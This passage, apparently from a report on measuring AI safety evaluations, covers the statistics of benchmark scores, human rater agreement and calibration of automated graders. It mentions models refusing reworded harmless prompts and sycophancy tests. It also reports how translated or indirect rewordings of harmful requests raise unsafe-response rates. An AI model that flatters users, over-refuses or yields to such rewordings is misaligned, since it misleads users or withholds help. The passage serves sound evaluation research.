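After finding that repeated runs did not change the labels, Zhou and colleagues tested whether different wordings did. They gave five models each of their 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The table shows the percentage of responses that the grader judged unsafe for three of the wordings, and the last column averages all five wordings.

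| Model | Original | Chinese | Indirect | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 15.7 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the least safe model on the original wording and the second safest on indirect questions. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant. Five of those showed fewer unsafe responses, and the other, GPT-4o mini in Chinese, showed more.

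Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that testing a single wording underestimates the danger. They counted the requests that got an unsafe response in at least one of the five forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely to 27.8% of requests by this count, compared with 14.9% in the original form alone. Across the five models, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in another.

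A count of this kind cannot fall when a laboratory adds wordings. It suits a measurand such as "the share of harmful requests that succeed for someone who tries five wordings", which is relevant to determined misuse. For someone who asks once, the average across wordings is more relevant, and by that measure three of the five models looked *less* safe on the original wording than across all five forms. Whether a single wording makes a model look safer than it is therefore depends on the measurand. The five forms are also a narrow sample, since three of the four rewordings used the same Chinese translation system.

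The experiment also shows why paraphrases shouldn't count as independent items. If the five forms had failed independently, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. In a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, models answered the original but refused the reworded version in 6% to 18% of cases.

### Answer format and test software

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because software can mark them cheaply, but people rarely talk to chatbots that way. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the models gave acceptable answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 did best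 in open-ended form. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the models scored 94.3% in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form.

Gringras used software to extract the multiple-choice answers and a language model to grade the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine any change in the models' answers with a change in scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested five ways of presenting questions on ability tests, using 140,000 responses from four models, and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could extract the answer. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the grader's instructions changed the rate of responses judged harmful by up to 20.1 points.

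In real products, a model usually runs inside a scaffold, software that supplies its prompts and processes its output. In his main experiment, Gringras scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, comparing direct use with three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a critic to review its answers. Each of these two lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had set a margin of 2 points in advance, and his tests found that both effects fell within it. This is stronger evidence of stability than finding no significant difference, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect.

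The third scaffold, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies of the model and combined the results. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points. The copies usually did not see the answer options, so at least part of that fall may come from the altered question rather than from less safe behaviour. The average also hid opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

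Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The experiment included too few models and benchmarks to show whether such a score is nearly useless or rather good, and he argues that developers should not base release decisions on one.

### Model version

Even the model being tested can change without the tester noticing. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered questions intended for Gemini 3 Pro. Companies that host the same model may also run it with lower numerical precision or a shorter input limit. The network's *Best Practice* therefore advises evaluators to record the version, provider and settings, and to compare early results with published scores before starting a full run.

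### When several institutes run the same test

Metrologists often send one object to several laboratories and compare the readings. The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran a similar comparison in late 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights are public. They used standard ability tests because they wanted to study the testing method (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

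On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, Singapore first obtained 89.9%, more than five points from another institute's result. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and limited response length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

For SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, each institute deliberately wrote its own prompt. The UK scored 73.3 ± 0.4, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 ± 0.3. The US team had put more work into its prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. The gap between the UK and US scores is more than twenty times either error bar. Each error bar was calculated correctly but covered only the uncertainty within one set-up.

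In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, the UK, EU and Australian teams agreed on a common set-up for tests of hacking ability, and then each varied different settings. Changes to prompts and tools had no statistically significant effect, while higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate. (The report's key findings attribute this to Model F, but its detailed results show it for Model E.) The lack of significance is weak evidence that prompts and tools don't matter. Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% under one alternative prompt, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals were wide.

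### A small uncertainty budget

We can now give the 90% score from the beginning of this section a fuller error bar. We assume 40 seeds with five paraphrases each and a single run. We also assume that, in earlier trials, changing the answer format moved the score by up to 5 points either way, and changing the software and provider moved it by up to 2. If every value within each range is equally plausible, the standard uncertainty is the half-width divided by √3.

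| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Items, paraphrases and chance in one run | 3.7 points |
| Answer format | 2.9 points |
| Software and provider | 1.2 points |
| Combined | 4.8 points |

Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying the total by 1.96 gives an interval of about plus or minus 9 points, more than twice the first estimate of 4. Chance in the output has no separate line because the first line already includes it.

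The budget also helps a laboratory decide what to improve. Writing four times as many seeds would reduce the interval from 9.4 points to 7.1. Using a single answer format would reduce it to 7.5 with almost no extra work, but the score would measure the model's safety only in that format. The ministry in the earlier example would need to check that this is the format people will use.

### Why a precise score can still be wrong

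An uncertainty budget like this covers only the variation someone thought to look for. Singapore's first GSM8K score had a standard error of less than one point because the test had more than 1,300 questions, yet the correction moved the score by more than six points. Running the same code again would have given about 89.9% again. Gringras read the responses alongside their scores and found an error in his answer-extraction code that had created a false gap of 48 points. In the joint hacking exercise, the instructions for one puzzle named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

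Other laboratories can catch such faults by writing their own code, and a single laboratory can catch some of them by reading transcripts carefully. Neither method helps much when all the laboratories use the same faulty grader. To find that fault, they need a judgement of the responses from outside the test, usually from people.

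## Human ratings as the reference: who rates, and how much they disagree

For an outside check on its self-harm benchmark, a laboratory usually asks people to read and label the chatbot's replies. The labels depend on who the raters are, what instructions they follow and how the laboratory combines their answers. Even careful raters disagree, sometimes most widely about the replies that could do the most harm.

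### How a human label is made

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe each step in producing a set of safety ratings that other researchers have since reused many times. They started with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The figures below come from the 350-conversation part of the dataset.

Raters need a guideline that defines what counts as unsafe. DICES raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 safety questions about each conversation. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and policy breaches such as promoting a brand.

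Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. All of them rated all 350 conversations, whereas most projects collect three to five ratings per item. The team then discarded the ratings from 19 people, some of whom had answered suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, leaving 104 raters.

Professional raters often train before they start rating. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked clinicians to rate simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. The clinicians first trained on the guideline, and after every 30 conversations the team measured their agreement and gave them feedback.

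The last step is aggregation, which turns many answers into one label. In DICES, a rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any safety question. A rater who objected only to a brand endorsement therefore counted the same as one who saw a danger to life. Under this rule, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Most projects then combine the ratings from different raters, usually by majority vote.

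### Which raters can answer which question

End users can tell a laboratory whether they understood a reply, trusted it and would act on it. Crowdworkers, who are recruited online and paid for small tasks, can show how a wider public would react to a reply, if they resemble that public. Clinicians and other domain experts can judge whether advice matches good practice. Policy specialists, who write rating guidelines, can judge whether a reply breaks the rules as the developer intended them.

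None of these raters see what happens to the user afterwards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. An expert's label is a professional opinion about a reply, and experts may be much better at recognising good practice than at predicting harm.

Replacing one kind of rater with another can change a score a lot. An in-house trust and safety specialist also labelled each DICES conversation, and five others verified the label. This label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The specialists labelled 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd considered safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. Using the crowd's labels instead of the specialists' would lower the unsafe rate by 26 percentage points. The specialists may have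 noticed dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have enforced company rules that most people don't care about. The gap could be smaller for ordinary conversations, since people deliberately provoked the chatbot in these.

Users and experts can differ because they answer different questions. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. It compares experts' verdicts on the advice with participants' ratings of how confident they felt about following it and how difficult it seemed. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the responses that experts called perfect and the imperfect ones. Experts called only 22 responses perfect, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a laboratory should not treat a user's confidence in advice as evidence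 that the advice is correct.

### Measuring agreement

When nearly all responses are safe, two raters can agree on most of them by chance. Suppose they label 1,000 responses as follows.

| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: unsafe | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| First rater: safe | 40 | 900 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 responses, or 92%. The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is

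*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Here *pₑ* is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

The figure is so low because, as the table shows, when one rater calls a response unsafe, the other agrees only a third of the time. Yet both raters call exactly 6% of responses unsafe, so a laboratory that compared only their totals would wrongly think they agreed perfectly.

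Kappa also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If the raters agreed on 92% of responses but each called half of all responses unsafe, kappa would be 0.84. A low kappa on a test with few unsafe responses therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless. It is also hard to compare kappas from tests with different unsafe rates. Publishing the full table avoids much of this difficulty.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

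*α* = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*.

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and shuffled. In the example, *Dₒ* is 0.08 and 6% of the pooled labels are "unsafe", so *Dₑ* is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113, and alpha is also about 0.29. Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on a graded scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than the shuffled labels would.

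Researchers often follow Klaus Krippendorff's advice not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Such cut-offs are conventions, and a laboratory that needs only a rough ranking of chatbots can tolerate more disagreement than a regulator who must decide about individual replies.

### Differences between groups of raters

An overall figure can also hide differences between groups, so Aroyo and colleagues recruited a varied pool of raters and calculated agreement within each racial and ethnic group. The ordering of the groups depended partly on the statistic. By a chance-corrected measure, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

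Aroyo and colleagues also report that some demographic characteristics influenced perceptions of safety more than others. These results come from small groups, including 22 Latine and 13 multiracial raters, all in the US. They are good evidence that recruitment can affect a safety score, but they don't reliably show what any of these groups thinks in general. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as rough proxies for people's experiences.

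### What a majority vote hides

Most benchmarks discard such differences when they take a majority vote. Suppose 40% of the people from whom a laboratory recruits would find a certain reply unsafe. With a panel of three, the chance that at least two object is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

A panel of three labels the reply unsafe about 35% of the time, and a panel of five about 32% of the time. Two independent panels of three would label this reply differently in 46% of cases, even if every rater understood the guideline and answered honestly.

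Adding raters makes the majority label more stable but hides the minority view more completely. Suppose 40% of people find each of one chatbot's replies unsafe, and 5% find each of another's unsafe. The table shows the share of each chatbot's replies that a majority vote would label unsafe.

| Raters per reply | 40% of people object | 5% of people object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.1% |
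| 25 | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 2% | under 0.1% |

With 101 raters, the two chatbots look almost equally safe. If the laboratory reported the average share of people who object, the results would stay near 40% and 5% however many raters it used. The difference matters most when the people who object are the most likely to be harmed, such as people with a history of self-harm, whom other raters could easily outvote.

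Combining experts' ratings into a single label also hides where the experts disagreed. In Bentley and colleagues' study, three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, which produced 450 combined labels. The clinicians were unanimous on 75% of these and split two to one on the other 25%.

### More items or more raters?

A laboratory with a budget of 1,000 ratings has to choose between, say, 1,000 replies with one rater each and 50 replies with 20 raters each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulations to find the best split between the number of replies and the number of raters per reply.

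Pandita and colleagues began with five sets of existing human labels, covering toxic comments, the safety of DICES conversations, offensive language across 21 countries, and two questions about job-related tweets. For each set, they estimated how opinion typically divides on an item. Their simulator then created imaginary items, each with its own division of opinion, and drew human ratings from it. It also drew labels for two imaginary models. Model A's labels followed the same division as the human ratings, while random noise distorted model B's, so model A was better by construction. They then checked how often a significance test detected this, using budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeating each simulation 1,000 times.

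The best split depended on the scoring metric. "Accuracy" is how often a model's most common label for an item matches the raters' most common label. "Total variation" adds up the differences between the model's and the raters' label distributions. If 40% of the raters' labels and 50% of the model's labels for an item are "unsafe", the two differ by 10 points on "unsafe" and 10 on "safe", so total variation is 0.2. For one level of noise, the table gives the smallest budget that produced a statistically significant result, followed by the best number of raters per item for that budget.

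| Dataset | Accuracy: budget, raters per item | Total variation: budget, raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| DICES | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250, 1 | 250, 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. Larger panels smooth out some of model B's noise, so its most common label matches the raters' most common label more often and the two models become harder to distinguish. Total variation needs many raters because three are too few to show whether opinion divides 60 to 40 or 80 to 20.

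*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, concludes that the usual one, three or five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This fairly describes the results for total variation, but not those for accuracy. Even for total variation, the narrowest confidence intervals occurred with one to eight raters per item.

The large panels also leave very few items. With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover about six conversations, and with 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover one. The simulator draws all its items from a single distribution, so it does not penalize leaving out a whole kind of message. A real self-harm benchmark with six items would leave out most of what the health ministry cares about. The simulated models also assign labels, as an automated grader does, so the results apply only indirectly to a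 laboratory that wants people to rate a chatbot's replies. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their predictions against newly collected ratings.

Earlier studies gave seemingly conflicting advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reported that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make better use of a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Both may be right, because a second rater adds little information about how opinions are split. In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations with the least noise, results for total variation got worse as the panel grew to ten raters and improved only with larger panels.

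### When the same people rate many items

The *Forest vs Tree* simulator drew every rating independently, as if a new person judged each item. In practice, a strict rater is strict on item after item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, and keeping those batches together raised the total number of ratings needed for the accuracy measure from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, accounting for shared raters raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 for two measures that compare distributions. For accuracy, the best number was 40, compared with one in the earlier simulator. A laboratory should therefore run such a simulation on ratings like its own before using anyone else's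 numbers.

Suppose the share of replies each person would call unsafe varies across the population with a standard deviation of 15 points. If three people rate every reply, differences in their strictness alone give the estimated unsafe rate a standard error of 15/√3, or 8.7 points. The 95% interval is then about plus or minus 17 points, even with 10,000 replies. Having thirty people rate every reply would reduce it to about plus or minus 5 points. Most of this error cancels when a laboratory compares two chatbots rated by the same people, but not when a regulator compares one chatbot with a fixed pass mark.

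### Two panels of clinicians

Two studies from 2026 show how much agreement can vary among professionals in the same field. In one, by Bentley and colleagues, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations for VERA-MH, a suicide-risk benchmark. Three clinicians rated each conversation on a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). All six clinicians work for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, so outside clinicians might agree less.

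Even here, when two clinicians differed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other, which occurred in about one in 20 of all paired ratings. The scoring rule probably contributes, because ticking a single serious fault moves the rating from the best category to the worst.

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings due to differences between the replies rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Alpha, another reliability measure, ranged from −0.20 to 0.21.

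Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2. Of the replies that another psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave 96% a 2. According to the interviews, the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other accepted a reply that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A steady gap like this is enough to make alpha negative, because every reply then gets one high and one low rating.

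Raters also disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but the difference is small, though statistically significant. On a five-point scale, the average spread of ratings was 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. They also write that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but their figures show slightly more disagreement about replies on hallucinations.

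The very low correlations may exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. Their average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2, and an intraclass correlation falls when the replies are similar in quality, much as kappa falls when almost all replies are safe. Jafari and colleagues also describe a score of 5 on the harm scales first as the best score and later as the most harmful, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries saw the most harm or the least.

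Several differences between the studies could explain the gap in agreement, including the raters' shared employer and the kind of scale. A particularly informative difference is that VERA-MH's developers had already decided the question that divided the psychiatrists. Their guideline says that failing to remind a user that the chatbot is an AI is "suboptimal", and a clinician can apply that rule without agreeing with it.

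### Noise to remove or information to keep

One view is that disagreement is mainly noise, which better guidelines and training can reduce. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, reports that narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them helped to raise agreement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write the criteria, and non-specialist raters then applied them with substantial agreement. If people agree once they have clear criteria, it would be a mistake to present their earlier confusion as a diversity of values.

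Jafari and colleagues argue instead that the psychiatrists understood the scales but disagreed about what a chatbot should do. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. If, as one of them put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," more discussion could not uncover a correct answer and might produce agreement only through group pressure. An average of their ratings would represent nobody's clinical judgement.

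The interviews make this explanation plausible, but the study can't show how much of the disagreement it accounts for. Only three psychiatrists took part, and each rated every reply once. If they had rated some replies again a month later, the team could have measured how often each contradicted their own earlier ratings. Jafari and colleagues also concede that further calibration might have resolved some differences.

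*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these views by separating three causes of disagreement. Some raters make mistakes, such as judging the user's message when the instructions ask about the chatbot's reply. Better training and quality control can fix this. Some guidelines are ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, leaves open whether a reply may quote a slur to explain it. The developer can rewrite such a rule. Other raters understand the rule but reject the value judgement behind it. More training won't fix this, and a majority vote may discard the minority's view.

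To find out which cause is at work, Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple rule to each rater's past labels. They use software to check each text for 483 concepts, such as mentions of weapons, and then estimate which of these lead the rater to choose "unsafe". The rules predicted more than 80% of the labels that language models had assigned. In the DICES ratings, they found systematic differences between demographic groups in which safety concerns took priority. The method needs no extra work from raters, who may not be able to explain their own decisions accurately. However, a rule that links weapons to "unsafe" doesn't show whether the rater misread the text or holds a real conviction, so someone still has to look at the disputed cases.

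A single label is appropriate when the measurand has a definite answer that careful people can find, such as whether a reply gives a working crisis number. If two clinicians disagree about that, one of them has probably made a mistake or the guideline needs an extra sentence. A distribution is better when people understand the question but still disagree, as they may about whether to send a reluctant adult to a crisis line. It also fits when the measurand is itself a share of people, such as the proportion of users who would find a reply offensive.

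The two causes can overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Clarifying an ambiguous rule often requires choosing between values, and raters will then agree more even though the dispute remains. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the rule is right, and whose values the rule should reflect is a policy question.

A laboratory can at least decide that question deliberately. Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating agreement for each question before deciding whether to average the answers, asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending the most disputed replies for human review. Publishing every rating, as Aroyo and colleagues did, also lets others apply a different rule. For example, a ministry could treat a reply as unsafe if at least one rater in five objected, and recalculate the scores without collecting new ratings.

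## Checking automated graders against people

People can label a few hundred replies carefully, but a laboratory that tests ten chatbots on 2,000 messages each has 20,000 replies to label. Automated graders now do most of this work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to establish the practice, justified it on the grounds that human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and that nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that judges open-ended answers.

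A laboratory can check its grader against people and use the result to correct the benchmark's score. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators instead either treat the grader's labels as ground truth or adjust them using rules of thumb, such as combining the labels from several differently worded prompts.

### How to calibrate a grader

The laboratory first draws a sample of responses for people to label. The sample should come from the same models and the same kinds of message as the benchmark, because a grader's error rate on easy responses is a poor guide to its error rate on hard ones. If only 5% of responses are unsafe, a random sample needs about 2,000 responses to include 100 unsafe ones. Laboratories therefore often label a larger share of the responses that the grader flagged, which saves effort but distorts the error rates unless someone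 corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a grader flags 240 of 2,000 replies, and its true sensitivity and specificity are 80% and 95%. If people label 150 flagged replies and 150 passed ones, and the laboratory counts all the labels equally, sensitivity will appear to be about 97% and specificity about 72%. This happens because the sample underrepresents passed replies, which include every dangerous reply the grader missed. The laboratory can correct the estimates by weighting each label by the number of replies it represents, which is 1.6 for a flagged reply and about 12 for a passed one.

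Human raters should label replies without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model that wrote them. A rater who knows that the grader flagged a reply may look for a reason to agree. The raters and the grader also need the same definition of "unsafe", or the comparison will count differences in definition as mistakes by the grader.

The laboratory then counts how often the grader agrees with people. In the example used from here on, people judged 100 responses unsafe and 200 safe. The grader flagged 80 of the unsafe responses and passed 190 of the safe ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.80 and its estimated specificity is 0.95.

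### Correcting the score

The formula derived earlier turns the flagged rate into an estimate of the true unsafe rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which summarizes the test's quality and equals 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

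Suppose the grader flags 12% of 2,000 replies from model A and 6% of 2,000 replies from model B. The corrected rates are 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%, for A and 0.01/0.75, or 1.3%, for B. The raw rates are too high for both models because this grader's false alarms outnumber its misses when the true unsafe rate is below 20%. The two cancel at 20%, and above that the raw rate is too low. If the grader flagged fewer than 5% of a model's replies, the formula would give a negative rate, which a laboratory would report as zero.

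### The uncertainty of the corrected score

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the benchmark and from both halves of the calibration sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance. Write *q* for the flagged rate on *n* replies, *p* for the corrected rate, *s₁* for the sensitivity measured on *m₁* unsafe responses, and *s₀* for the specificity measured on *m₀* safe ones. The variance is then

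[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *s₀*(1 − *s₀*)/*m₀* + *p*² *s₁*(1 − *s₁*)/*m₁*] / *J*².

The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.2 points for model A and 2.1 for model B. Model B's 95% interval is therefore 1.3% plus or minus about 4 points, so we can't tell from this test whether B ever gives an unsafe reply.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which accounts for about three quarters of A's variance and nearly nine tenths of B's. The next table shows how the results change if the true specificity is one point lower or higher than the estimate.

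| True specificity | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 8.1 points |
| 95% | 9.3% | 1.3% | 8.0 points |
| 96% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 7.9 points |

Both rates rise together, so the difference between them hardly changes. The standard error of the difference is only about 1.3 points, and A is clearly worse than B even though B's own rate is so uncertain. Having people label 1,000 safe responses instead of 200 would lower the standard error of B's rate to about 1.2 points, but labelling more unsafe responses would barely change it.

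Lee and colleagues simulated an imperfect grader (90% sensitivity and 70% specificity) with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels to check how often such intervals contain the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals calculated from the raw scores almost never did, except at a few true rates where the grader's errors cancelled out.

### When the grader errs differently on two models

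The small standard error of the difference depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. Suppose A often mentions medication in careful replies and the grader wrongly flags many of them, so the grader's specificity is 89% on A but still 95% on B. The corrected rates are then 1.4% and 1.3%, and the 8-point difference shrinks to about 0.1 points.

A laboratory can guard against this by calibrating the grader separately on each model. With 300 labels per model, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.3 points to about 3. The interval then runs from roughly 2 to 14 points, so A still looks worse, but the laboratory needs twice as many labels and gets a much less precise estimate.

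*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared calibration can go wrong. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers. The correct answers are known, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in points.

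| | Biology: Mistral | Biology: Gemma 4 | Mathematics: Mistral | Mathematics: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Formula, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Separate calibration, tuned method | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

(The tuned method in the last row is a form of prediction-powered inference, explained below.)

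In biology, the raw labels put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. The corrected 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in a false conclusion. The graders' error rates explain why. Youden's *J* was 0.38 and 0.53 for the two graders on Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's, where they were barely better than guessing. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any calibration error.

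A laboratory could have anticipated that problem by measuring *J* for each model. Measuring *J* would have helped less in mathematics, where the two models' values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of *J* as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration. He recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and *J* for every model, state whether they shared the calibration, and weaken their claims when *J* is low.

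Results from two subjects and two models can't show how often such reversals occur, and safety graders may do better or worse than these graders did. Sharing a calibration between models is tempting because it saves the expense of human labels, but a laboratory would need those labels for the new model to show that sharing is justified.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general method that does not require estimates of sensitivity or specificity. It uses a large set of machine predictions and a small set of trusted labels. The analyst measures the predictions' average error on the small set, then subtracts it from the result on the large set.

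For model A, the grader flags 12% of the 2,000 replies. Suppose people label another 300 replies from A, chosen at random, and call 32 of them unsafe, while the grader flags 40. The grader's rate is too high by 8 in 300, or 2.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 2.7, or 9.3%. The variance of this estimate is the variance of the grader's labels divided by 2,000, plus the variance of its errors divided by 300.

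The method works with any grader, however strange its errors, and also with severity scores, medians and regression coefficients. It does need the labelled replies to be a random sample from the same source as the rest. When the grader is poor, it can also give a wider interval than the human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes that second problem with a weight, *λ*, on the grader's contribution:

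estimate = people's rate + *λ* × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the labelled set).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader. The analyst picks the value that minimizes the variance, here about 0.5 for model A and 0.15 for model B. The table compares the methods on the running example, assuming the grader has the error rates estimated above. The first method uses 300 human labels shared between the models, while the others need 300 for each model.

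| Method | Standard error, A | Standard error, B |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Human labels only | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| The same with tuned *λ* | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

For model B, people alone do far better than the correction formula, and the tuned method improves on them only slightly. (A sample of 300 would contain only about four unsafe replies from B, so a careful analyst would replace the standard error with an exact interval.)

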